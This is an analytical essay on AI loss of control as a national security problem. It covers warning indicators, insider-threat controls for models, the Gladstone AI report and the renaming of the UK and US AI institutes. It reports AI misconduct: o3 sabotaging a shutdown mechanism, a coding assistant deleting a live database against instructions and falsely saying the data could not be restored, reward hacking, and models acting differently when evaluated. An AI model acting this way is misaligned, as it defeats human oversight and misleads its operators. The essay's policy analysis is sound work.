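If the laboratory instead finds that its model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop, the analyst has no enemy to name. Researchers have tried to address this problem by treating the AI system as an actor, watching for warning signs, and borrowing methods for dealing with disloyal employees.

#### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organization RAND, offered a list of dangers to a Senate armed services subcommittee in March 2025. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre argues that AGI might:

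1. give one country a sudden "wonder weapon," such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back;
2. shift the balance of power more gradually, as some militaries adopt it better than others;
3. help nonexperts make dangerous weapons;
4. become an independent actor beyond human control;
5. cause instability as countries race to build it, or act on mistaken beliefs about what a rival has.

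Loss of control falls under the fourth problem, which Mitre calls "artificial entities." He describes a system with advanced programming skills that breaks out of its confines, acts across computer networks and, in the extreme, resists attempts to turn it off. The harm could be unintentional. This framing lets defense planners consider the problem alongside dangers they already know, without inventing a foreign enemy. Mitre also recommends preparing contingency plans for it, which defense ministries know how to do.

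But the list contains no probabilities, dates or thresholds, so officials can use it to check a strategy for gaps but not to decide which problem deserves the most money. Describing an AI system as an actor on the global stage also suggests a single entity with purposes, like a small hostile state. People might instead lose control through thousands of minor failures, or because they stop checking what their systems do. And the problems are connected, which is easy to miss in a list. A country that races to get the first problem's wonder weapon may test its systems less carefully and make loss of control more likely.

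#### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies have long watched for signs that an attack may be coming, such as troop movements. Applying this to AI requires some agreement on which signs to watch for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

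*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators and a warning scale. In the paper, an indicator is a behavior to watch for, and an indication is evidence that the behavior has occurred. The indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization (competently pursuing a goal the designers didn't intend) and gradual drift in behavior. The scale runs from level 0, with no indications anywhere, to level 5, where control has broken down and harm is widespread.

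The approach is useful because it directs attention to things people can observe and lets officials prepare a response for each level without first agreeing on whether an AI system has intentions. The US military's definition of an indicator refers to the "intention or capability of an adversary," which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues replace with behaviors of AI systems that could signal progress toward loss of control.

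It is harder to establish whether the behaviors signal a coming loss of control. Analysts know that mobilization often comes before an invasion because they have many past wars to study. There are no past AI catastrophes to study, so nobody knows which behaviors would come before one or how often those behaviors would occur without one following. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments or in use, and also that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. Both statements can be true only if the link between the behaviors and loss of control is still a hypothesis.

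Some of their examples are much stronger than others. In one experiment by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials, a result that bears directly on control. They also count security flaws in AI-written code as a sign of goal misgeneralization, citing an analysis that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code in some 7,700 files. A simpler explanation, which they mention, is that models learn from public code with the same flaws. An early-warning system that counts ordinary bugs will produce many false alarms.

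One of the paper's own cases could fit two levels of the scale. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. As an isolated incident in real use, this belongs at level 2, "medium." But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find signs of deception, self-preservation and scheming in it, and their description of level 4, "severe," includes three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. They decline to say which level applies today, which is honest. But it is unclear whether an incident has to meet all the conditions for a level or only some, and an official would need to know that before using the scale.

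They also acknowledge that loss of control might arrive by a route nobody has thought of, that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. They report evidence that models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. A period without worrying test results could therefore mean that systems are safe or that the tests no longer reveal unsafe behavior.

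The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarizes a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials, researchers and industry representatives at the US Capitol. Participants thought existing benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. The federation suggests watching instead for abilities such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision. These abilities would show that a system could do more damage if control failed, but a perfectly obedient system might also have them.

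*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control mainly by its consequences. It uses "deviation" for events too small to reach the economic threshold in the US government's Strategic National Risk Assessment, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that people could still contain, and "strict" loss of control for damage that is permanent and as severe as possible. An analyst using these terms could give a separate probability for each, which would avoid the ambiguity of the 33% estimate in IST's survey.

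#### The model as an insider

A government agency that gives an AI model access to its files is trusting something whose reasons it cannot fully see, as it does when it gives an employee access. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends treating models in high-stakes government work as possible insider threats, since they may have access to classified information and secure networks and could use that access for sabotage or leaks.

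This is the most practical of the three solutions because an agency can limit a model's access without first determining its intent. Agencies already restrict employees to the files they need, record what they do and require a second person's approval for dangerous actions. They can apply the same controls to a model, whether the risk is a mistake, an outside attacker's instructions or a goal of the model's own. In their guidance on AI agents, the NSA and allied agencies similarly recommend gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight.

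Some practitioners already use the word "insider" this way. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, security chief of the software company SailPoint, counts AI agents among insiders. This goes further than the guide he was commenting on, which came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

The comparison also makes likelihood easier to handle, because the agency controls how often it uses the model. In another invented example, a model obeys a stop instruction in all 300 test runs. With no failures in $n$ independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence, or 1% here. If the agency then runs 10,000 similar tasks a month, it could see up to about 100 failures a month. It might accept that rate for sorting mail but not for managing a weapons network. The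 calculation fails if the model behaves better in tests than in use.

The comparison to a disloyal employee doesn't extend to motive. Lawfare, a national security publication, notes that AI models do not betray people for money, ideology, coercion or ego, the usual concerns of counterintelligence. An investigator can't look for gambling debts, and the threat of prison won't deter a model. But testers can put a model through the same situation ten thousand times with small changes, which no agency can do with an employee.

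Human and AI threats also differ in scale. A human traitor is usually one person among many loyal colleagues, who may notice something odd. An agency might run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaw, and might use some copies to check the work of others. Requiring approval from two copies would then offer much less protection than requiring it from two people.

Insider controls also protect only the organization that applies them. They can limit what a model does inside an intelligence agency, but not what a system does after it escapes from its developer or when a careless operator runs it elsewhere. An insider-threat program at Hugging Face would not have covered the AI agent that broke into its systems, because the agent came from outside.

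## What did the report commissioned by the US State Department do with safety research?

In February 2024, Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs American officials on AI, delivered *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) to the US State Department. The company was trying to turn AI safety research into a plan the department could act on. It wrote the report for officials whose job is to stop the spread of weapons, and chose its vocabulary to suit them.

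### A nonproliferation office and its contractor

Jeremie and Edouard Harris began briefing the government on AI risk in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, many officials agreed the risks were significant but said some other team was responsible. Late that year the brothers found a receptive office, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In October 2022, after more briefings, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000 according to public records.

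The company had therefore helped to persuade its customer before it started the research. Edouard Harris later wrote that the team began with "concerns, but no preconceptions." That is hard to accept in full, because the team had already spent a year warning officials.

The 247-page report took thirteen months and more than 200 conversations with people in the US, UK and Canadian governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading AI laboratories. Jeremie Harris said in the GZERO interview *Avoiding extinction* that the team also spoke to skeptics, and that government experts on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. The first page carries a notice that the report's views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

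Unlike intelligence analysts, Gladstone was free to advocate a policy, and it called its report an action plan. The third author, former Defense Department official Mark Beall, had left Gladstone by the time the report came out in March 2024, and he launched a political action committee for AI safety legislation that same day.

### Safety research in the language of nonproliferation

An earlier report to the department, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), stays closer to the technical literature. Comparing it with the plan shows how the language changed in less than four months.

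The main danger in the survey, apart from deliberate misuse, is alignment failure, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Harris and colleagues give two examples from games. An OpenAI agent trained to maximize its score in a boat race learned to circle and ram walls to collect points instead of finishing. Another agent learned a game in which the coin it had to reach was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old location. Based on such cases, and on chatbots that learn to please their human raters with long but false answers, Harris and colleagues write that alignment failure "is already happening."

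In the plan's executive summary, Harris and colleagues pair weaponization with loss of control and mention alignment failure only in a footnote, as a cause. The newer term, "loss of control," is easier for an official to grasp because it describes the outcome, but it doesn't cover every alignment failure, such as a boat that rams walls in a video game. Researchers can reproduce alignment failure in small systems, whereas the loss of control described in the footnote, in which a system is so capable that it defeats all efforts to contain it, was a forecast. A reader who sees only "loss of control" cannot tell which part of the argument rests on experiments.

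The plan's summary also omits a useful piece of diplomatic advice from the survey. The survey suggests framing international talks around alignment, arguing that unsolved alignment endangers every developer and so gives rivals a reason to cooperate, while fear of weaponization gives them a reason to race.

#### Proliferation

The survey describes the open release of a large model as "an irreversible proliferation event." Open release means publishing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. "Irreversible" is accurate because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The survey also cites experiments in which developers accidentally stripped the safety training from open models, using less than a dollar's worth of computing.

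The comparison with nuclear weapons fits less well in other ways. Inspectors can achieve a great deal by stopping most transfers of weapons-grade uranium, which is scarce and hard to make, but almost nothing by stopping most copies of a file. Most people who download a model do nothing harmful with it, and some use it for defense, so counting every new user as proliferation makes a ban on release look more clearly justified than it is. Edouard Harris seemed to recognize this when he told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had looked for ways to avoid recommending restrictions.

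Like Gladstone, the Institute for Security and Technology has made a nuclear comparison. Its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* refers to "risks akin to nuclear proliferation" when discussing openly shared models.

#### Breakout timelines

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Harris and colleagues define an AI breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. As an example, they describe rules that would keep this time at 18 months for an equivalent of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, under worst-case assumptions. The measure appeals to officials because they would know how long they had to prepare, and could try to lengthen that time by restricting access to chips.

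But the material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the cost of matching a given AI model falls quickly. The 2023 survey puts the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $5 million, and estimates that a model of similar quality would cost a tenth as much three years later. Suppose GPT-4 followed the same path, and an actor spending a fixed amount per month needed 18 months to match it at the outset. Three years later, the same actor would need

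$$\frac{18\ \text{months}}{10} = 1.8\ \text{months}.$$

A regulator would have to cut the actor's spending on computing by 90% to restore the original 18 months. The plan concedes, in a passage quoted by TIME, that better algorithms could eventually make it "impractical" to contain advanced AI by controlling computing power. It suggests that a regulator explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but says this might prove unfeasible.

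The 18-month breakout timeline also leaves out theft. According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, the full report judges that attempts to steal models from leading laboratories are "likely to succeed" unless the government directly helps the laboratories. A thief doesn't need to train a model and would have one as soon as the theft succeeded. Matching GPT-4 also does not give an actor anything comparable to a bomb. The breakout timeline is a reasonable measure of how fast the ability to train large models spreads, but an official could easily mistake it for an estimate of the time until an attack.

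#### Indications and warnings

For monitoring, the plan proposes an "indications and warnings" framework, based on the intelligence practice that IST later adapted to loss of control. The practice suits theft and misuse better than loss of control, because they involve an adversary to watch.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) bases its early warning system on software security, where people who find a flaw report it to those who can defend against it. This approach has an advantage for AI because much of the evidence comes from developers testing their own models rather than from spying on an enemy.

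#### "WMD-like"

The plan opens with the claim that progress in AI is creating new categories of "WMD-like" and "WMD-enabling" catastrophic risks. The clearer term, "WMD-enabling," covers cases such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, which is plainly part of the bureau's work. "WMD-like" implies that AI itself could do harm on the scale of a nuclear or biological attack, whether someone directs it or it escapes control. The comparison applies only to scale. Unlike nerve agents, AI is also used to improve productivity, and the 2023 survey begins by calling the applications of AI "disproportionately positive."

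The claim had also become stronger. In November 2023, the claim was that AI would "plausibly introduce WMD-level risks" over the next four years. By February 2024, it was that AI was already creating "WMD-like" risks. The headline of Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024) went further, saying that AI "is Creating New Categories of Weapons of Mass Destruction," without the "-like" or the word "risks."

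### The citations behind "WMD-like"

Harris and colleagues attach four citations to that opening claim, which vary a great deal in what they can support.

The report cites the "Risks" section of its authors' own 2023 survey, which is less circular than it looks because the survey has a long bibliography. The survey documents real harm from AI, including malware and impersonation scams, but says the effects had not yet been catastrophic because the systems were too limited. Its larger claims are predictions. It called it "very likely" that within three years AI would show at least some of a list of abilities that included executing catastrophic malware attacks, assisting in bioweapon design and directing swarms of autonomous agents. Those three years ended in November 2026, and the prediction has held up fairly well, at least for hacking, given what Claude Mythos can do. The survey is therefore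 better evidence for a warning about the near future than for a statement about early 2024.

The most technical citation is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), a paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues that proves theorems about idealized agents. A simplified case shows why keeping options open is the best policy for most possible goals. An agent can switch itself off, which leads to one end state, or carry on, which lets it choose among three others. If the reward for each of the four end states is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. The probability that the agent's best policy avoids switching off is then 3/4, or $n/(n+1)$ if carrying on leads to $n$ end states.

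The result is real and gives a reason to worry about systems that resist shutdown. But it concerns optimal agents with goals that nobody has chosen, whereas developers choose training goals deliberately and training doesn't produce optimal agents. The paper has no experiments on large language models and no estimate of harm. In the 2023 survey, Harris and colleagues go much further, writing that a system which prevents its own shutdown, resists correction and gathers resources without limit "will necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction." They may be right about a system that does all of this, but the theorems don't show that anyone will build one.

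The plan also cites an August 2022 tweet by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark predicted that reinforcement learning, code-writing models and ransomware profits would combine to make malware "extremely bad", probably in one or two years. This was an informed guess by someone in a position to know the technology, but Clark did not mention mass destruction or give a measure of "extremely bad". The AI-assisted extortion campaign that Gabbard described to the Senate took place in August 2025, a year after the end of the period Clark predicted.

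The strongest support comes from written testimony that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Amodei reported that the company had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether models could help make biological weapons. The models could supply some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Based on a straightforward extrapolation, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would supply all of them within two to three years. This safety finding and forecast bear directly on "WMD-enabling", but Anthropic was describing its own product and gave too little detail for outsiders to check. The testimony lends little support to the idea that an AI system could itself be like a weapon of mass destruction.

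### The poll and the anonymous staff

When the plan came out, Edouard Harris promoted it in a Twitter thread. *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024), a long commentary by a blogger who writes about AI, reproduces the thread. Harris wrote that in December 2023 the team had "quietly polled a handful of frontier AI researchers" about the chance of ending up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome during 2024. The answers ranged from 4% to 20%.

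These estimates are startlingly high for a single year, and they are hardly comparable with IST's survey, in which most respondents put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 below 5%. The poll covered a handful of people whom the pollsters apparently knew and chose, and they cannot represent the staff of several laboratories. It is also unclear what they were estimating. The world could have started down "a path to" catastrophe in 2024 without anyone noticing, so the fact that the year ended calmly neither confirms nor refutes their estimates. The poll is evidence that some insiders were very worried, but an official should not put its percentages into a threat assessment.

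The interviews are more useful where they describe conditions inside a laboratory. One person said that their laboratory expected to build an AGI soon but lacked the means to contain it. Others thought their employers' security was too weak to stop a determined thief. Here too the wording changed between documents. In the survey, the authors "assess" that security at many laboratories is inadequate to resist a campaign by a state. In the plan, a nearly identical sentence presents this as the private judgment of many of the laboratories' own technical staff, and "a sophisticated attacker" replaces the state. The later version is better because it identifies the source of the judgment, but it still doesn't say how many staff held this view or how many disagreed.

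The plan warns regulators not to rely heavily on tests of AI models, because developers who know the questions can train a model to pass them. TIME reports that an unnamed expert accused one laboratory of doing so. The plan adds that tests can reveal dangerous abilities but cannot "confirm the absence" of them. That is correct, but it complicates the plan's proposal to let a regulator permit larger models once there is enough evidence that existing ones are safe. If tests can never show that a model is safe, the regulator would need other evidence, such as an understanding of how the model works, which researchers did not have in 2024.

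### The plan

Harris and colleagues arrange their recommendations in five "lines of effort," a military planning term:

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards, within one to three years | An observatory to monitor advanced AI, a task force, temporary rules for developers, and controls on chips and other supplies |
| 2. Preparedness | Training for officials, a warning framework and contingency plans |
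| 3. Research | Federal funding for safety and alignment research, and safety standards |
| 4. Law, after about four years | A licensing agency, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers |
| 5. International agreement | Safeguards in international law, an agency to verify compliance, and joint supply controls with allies |

The licensing agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would have the most power. Developers would need its permission to train and deploy models that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and training above a higher limit would be illegal. TIME reports that the plan's example of a limit is just above the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. The plan also recommends that the authorities consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail sentences for violators.

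The report justifies such severe measures on the grounds that the possible harm is extreme, uncertain and irreversible. A government can lift a limit that turns out to be unnecessary, but it cannot take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. That is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it supports restricting the release of weights more than stopping all training above GPT-4's scale, because a company can still delete a model that it has kept private and secure. The report's reply would be that companies don't keep their models secure, so the case for stopping training depends heavily on the interviews about security.

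### Headlines, critics and defenders

Press coverage focused on the report's most frightening phrase. A widely copied news story, *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene*, took its title from a passage about the worst case. In the executive summary, human extinction appears in a footnote that defines catastrophic risk. Some coverage also made it unclear whose views the report expressed. CDO Magazine called the report government "authorized," although the government had funded but not endorsed it.

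Zvi, who already agreed with much of the diagnosis, praised the plan for being concrete but thought the report's findings would not convince an informed skeptic of AI risk. This seems fair, because the report contains anonymous worries and familiar arguments but few results that an outsider could test. Zvi also thought the computing limits were too strict, and suggested agreeing on the structure of the rules first and negotiating the numbers afterward.

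Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold without an external shock. Under existing policy, training above a threshold triggered reporting and other duties but was not banned. Allen also asked whether a ban on open models would just move their developers to Europe.

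Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, raises a more basic objection to any limit on computing by asking whether a model's risks change at some particular amount. If they don't, a limit will restrict harmless large models and miss dangerous small ones. A ban at GPT-4's scale would also have forbidden many of the models expected by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed $10^{25}$ operations of training by then, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that amount.

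The report's answer to this criticism is that it never recommends a particular number, which is accurate. Its summary says that regulators should set their own thresholds and update them, and that some of its recommendations "may be flawed." But readers will treat an example as a proposal when it is the only figure they have. Jeremie Harris defended the plan to GZERO in milder terms, saying that the question was not how to stop AI development but how to introduce "common-sense safeguards" that researchers themselves often wanted. That description is hard to reconcile with making some training runs a crime.

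### What governments had taken up by late 2026

The proposals that matched existing policy did best. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for stronger enforcement of export controls on AI chips, closer alignment of controls with allies, and government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary in an AI policy database, also lists research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among its priorities. These measures resemble Gladstone's first, third and fifth lines of effort. But the United States had restricted chip exports to China since 2022. The White House also introduces its plan by declaring a race for global dominance, whereas Gladstone wanted controls to gain time for regulation.

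The White House took the opposite course on open models and encouraged them. Preparedness was still largely a recommendation in November 2025, when the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) urged policymakers to become more aware of AI's dangers and able to respond quickly. The bureau had wanted the report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors, but in 2024 the State Department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added it.

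Congress did not create the licensing agency. Zvi's *RTFB* examines a 2024 model bill that would have set up an agency with the same name, along with permits, liability rules and emergency powers, though it isn't clear who borrowed from whom. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI development. By then, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

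Something like licensing arrived anyway, without the agency. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model. LawAI, a legal think tank, calls this a "de facto licensing regime." Anthropic has since proposed government testing modeled on aviation safety, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. A bipartisan bill would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. The international agency had made less progress, and leading scientists were still calling for a new international body in the summer of 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

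## What changes when safety is described as security?

Gladstone AI borrowed the vocabulary of weapons control for a single report. In 2025 Britain and the United States went further and removed "safety" from the names of the government institutes that test frontier models. Britain replaced it with "security," and the United States with "standards and innovation." Securitization theory describes how security language can change an issue, and the two institutes' remits and later work give some indication of how much of that change occurred.

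### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Governments handle most problems through ordinary politics, where they weigh competing goals and opponents can argue for a different balance. Securitization takes an issue out of that process. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to AI in the United States.

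Securitization starts with a speaker who has some authority, such as a minister or a well-known scientist. The speaker claims that an urgent threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually the nation, and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy or emergency powers. The audience, which might be a legislature or the public, then accepts or rejects the claim. If it rejects the claim, the attempt to securitize the issue has failed.

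Securitization theory describes how a claim about a threat wins acceptance, not whether the threat is real. A government can securitize something harmless, or leave a deadly problem to ordinary politics. Whether a warning about AI is correct therefore doesn't depend on a critic calling it "securitization" or an official accepting it. Judging the warning requires evidence about the AI system and the people who might misuse it.

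Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also use a milder category, risk-based securitization. A threat-based account names an enemy and justifies secrecy or unconstrained action, whereas a risk-based account describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. They coded 25 texts from government, technical organizations and the press. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20% of the codes they assigned concerned regulation and 2% concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 3% concerned regulation and 11% concerned militarization.

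Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language. This is plausible but not surprising, since a national security commission could hardly avoid military subjects. They coded only what speakers said, so their counts can't show whether any audience accepted it, and the theory depends on that acceptance.

Some speakers say that all of humanity is under threat, as the nonprofit Center for AI Safety did in a one-sentence 2023 statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nathan Sears, in a 2023 dissertation at the University of Toronto, asked why states so often fail to treat such dangers as matters of survival, and mainly blamed rivalry between great powers. When governments see one another as the main threat, they put national power ahead of everyone's safety. Buzan and Wæver had suggested a related reason, which is that humanity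 lacks the clear outsider that a nation can define itself against.

A measure that a government takes for its own security can also protect other countries. If the United States made AI companies guard their model weights more closely to keep them from China, terrorists would also find them harder to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up biological weapons programs for reasons of national security, and only later negotiated a worldwide ban. But a government that expects AI to decide a military contest may develop it less cautiously, and a frightened rival might even attack its data centers. Governments could describe any of these policies as "security," so the word alone is little help in predicting what will follow. The danger a government names and what it does about it matter more.

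### Britain kept most of the work

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the new body the mission of minimizing "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Both safety and security were in scope, and the document listed four areas for testing. The name changed on February 14, 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from later that year, shows what became of each area:

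| Area for testing in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons | Kept, with a new team for criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts, including bias, discrimination and manipulation | Bias and discrimination dropped, manipulation kept, and work added on economic disruption and overreliance on AI |
| System safety and security, such as whether safeguards work | Kept |
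| Loss of control | Kept |

The clearest loss was attention to bias. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was addressing both through other programs, including one that supports ways to reduce discrimination. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* warned that a whole range of harms might go unaddressed. The worry is reasonable, because supporting remedies for bias is different from testing frontier models for it before release, which the institute was well placed to do.

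The announcement was less clear about what would happen to loss of control. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which have a human culprit, and doesn't mention loss of control. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) repeats that list and concludes that the institute would limit itself to harms with a clear perpetrator. It compares this to worrying about an airplane's pilot while ignoring the safety of the airplane.

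Neither the speech nor the institute's later work supports that reading. The press release didn't mention loss of control, but Kyle said in the speech that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that the institute wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. According to its agenda, the AI Security Institute built a set of 50 tasks to test whether a model can copy itself across the internet, and planned tests for models that deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. Its alignment team studies systems that pursue harmful courses of action outside human control. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) announced funding for 60 alignment projects, in a program whose total funding had reached £27 million.

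Kyle's speech is an odd case for the theory. Kyle told a security conference that AI posed risks to Britain's "sovereignty and stability" and that countries must avoid losing control of it "at all costs," but also promised that the institute's testing would not be a barrier to selling AI or a "blocker to innovation." A minister who believed that survival was at stake would normally ask for more than tests that can't block a product's sale.

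Secrecy was the closest thing to an exceptional measure. Kyle told the institute to test models from any country, and said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. The research agenda leaves out the details of the institute's work on dual-use science. In 2023 the government had said the institute would make its work available to the world, though it already planned to withhold results it could not share safely.

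### The United States changed more

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST, the institute's 2024 strategy had two core principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only as part of the institute's old name.

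CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its job of testing models for national security risks. Its new remit adds assessing adversaries' AI and the state of international competition, and it has since published tests of Chinese models. Under the remit, CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

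The center's remit doesn't mention loss of control. It tells the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The words "such as" leave room for other subjects, and researchers can demonstrate some warning signs of loss of control, as Palisade did when OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. But nobody can demonstrate a catastrophe before it happens, so an official who wanted to exclude the subject could argue that the risk isn't "demonstrable."

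The remit does mention "covert, malicious behavior," but only in adversaries' AI systems. An American model with a hidden tendency to deceive its operators would be just as dangerous. The center could still test for this, since the US Department of Commerce promises elsewhere in the statement to look for vulnerabilities in both US and foreign systems. But given the remit's wording, the center may look hardest at foreign models.

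In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie is right that the testing survived, but Carvao better describes the whole remit, because most of the additions to it serve American industry or competition with rivals.

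Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He was in effect accusing earlier officials of securitizing AI, yet in the same statement he presented national security as the main reason for testing models.

### The objection from safety engineering

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the problem began before any institute changed its name. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They say that AI companies and AI safety organizations made it easier to put unreliable AI into military use by giving vaguer meanings to terms that were already well defined in military and industrial engineering. They call this "safety revisionism."

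The US Defense Department's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, shows what the older meaning of "safety" requires. Engineers list the hazards of a particular system in a particular use, rate each one by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and try first to remove the hazard by changing the design. An official must accept any remaining risk before the system goes into use, and a higher risk requires a more senior official. Software that acts without human intervention needs more rigorous analysis and testing than software that only informs a person's decision.

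In an invented example, an army wants a language model to translate intercepted messages for officers who choose targets. One hazard is a mistranslation that makes a civilian look like a fighter. Because the error could kill someone, it belongs in the standard's most severe category. Engineers would have to estimate how often the model makes such errors with the dialects and poor recordings of the actual operation. They could not get that estimate from a high score on a general language test or from evidence that the model refuses to help build a bomb. Khlaaf and West report a real case in which Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic.

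Khlaaf and West think "safety case" is one of the terms whose meaning AI companies have changed. In engineering, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead refers to setting a target for a model's safeguards on the basis of a safety case. Khlaaf and West object that this is backward, because society should first decide how much risk it will accept, and the safety case should then show whether the system stays within that limit.

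They make a similar complaint about "red-teaming." In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organization can detect it and respond. In AI, the term often means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. A defense official who hears that a model has a safety case and has been red-teamed could easily assume the model meets the military's usual requirements.

Those requirements can be much stricter than a typical AI test. Khlaaf and West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which rank safety functions by how often they may fail when needed. The lowest of the four levels allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest allows it in only 0.001% to 0.01%. The invented model that obeyed a stop instruction in all 300 test runs, and so might still fail up to about 1% of the time, would barely reach the second-lowest level. To show with 95% confidence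 that its failure rate was below 0.01%, testers would need about

$$n = \frac{3}{0.0001} = 30{,}000$$

independent runs without a single failure.

The objection is strongest where armed forces use AI themselves. According to Khlaaf and West, a Defense Department group called Task Force Lima was supposed to create a way to evaluate these models for defense, but it tested their general capabilities instead. Its successor was a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation." But Khlaaf and West don't show that vocabulary caused this. Armed forces have their own reasons to want new technology quickly, and the paper doesn't identify a system that passed a review only because the terms had changed. The paper also treats many of AI's dangerous capabilities as speculative, which became harder to defend after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face.

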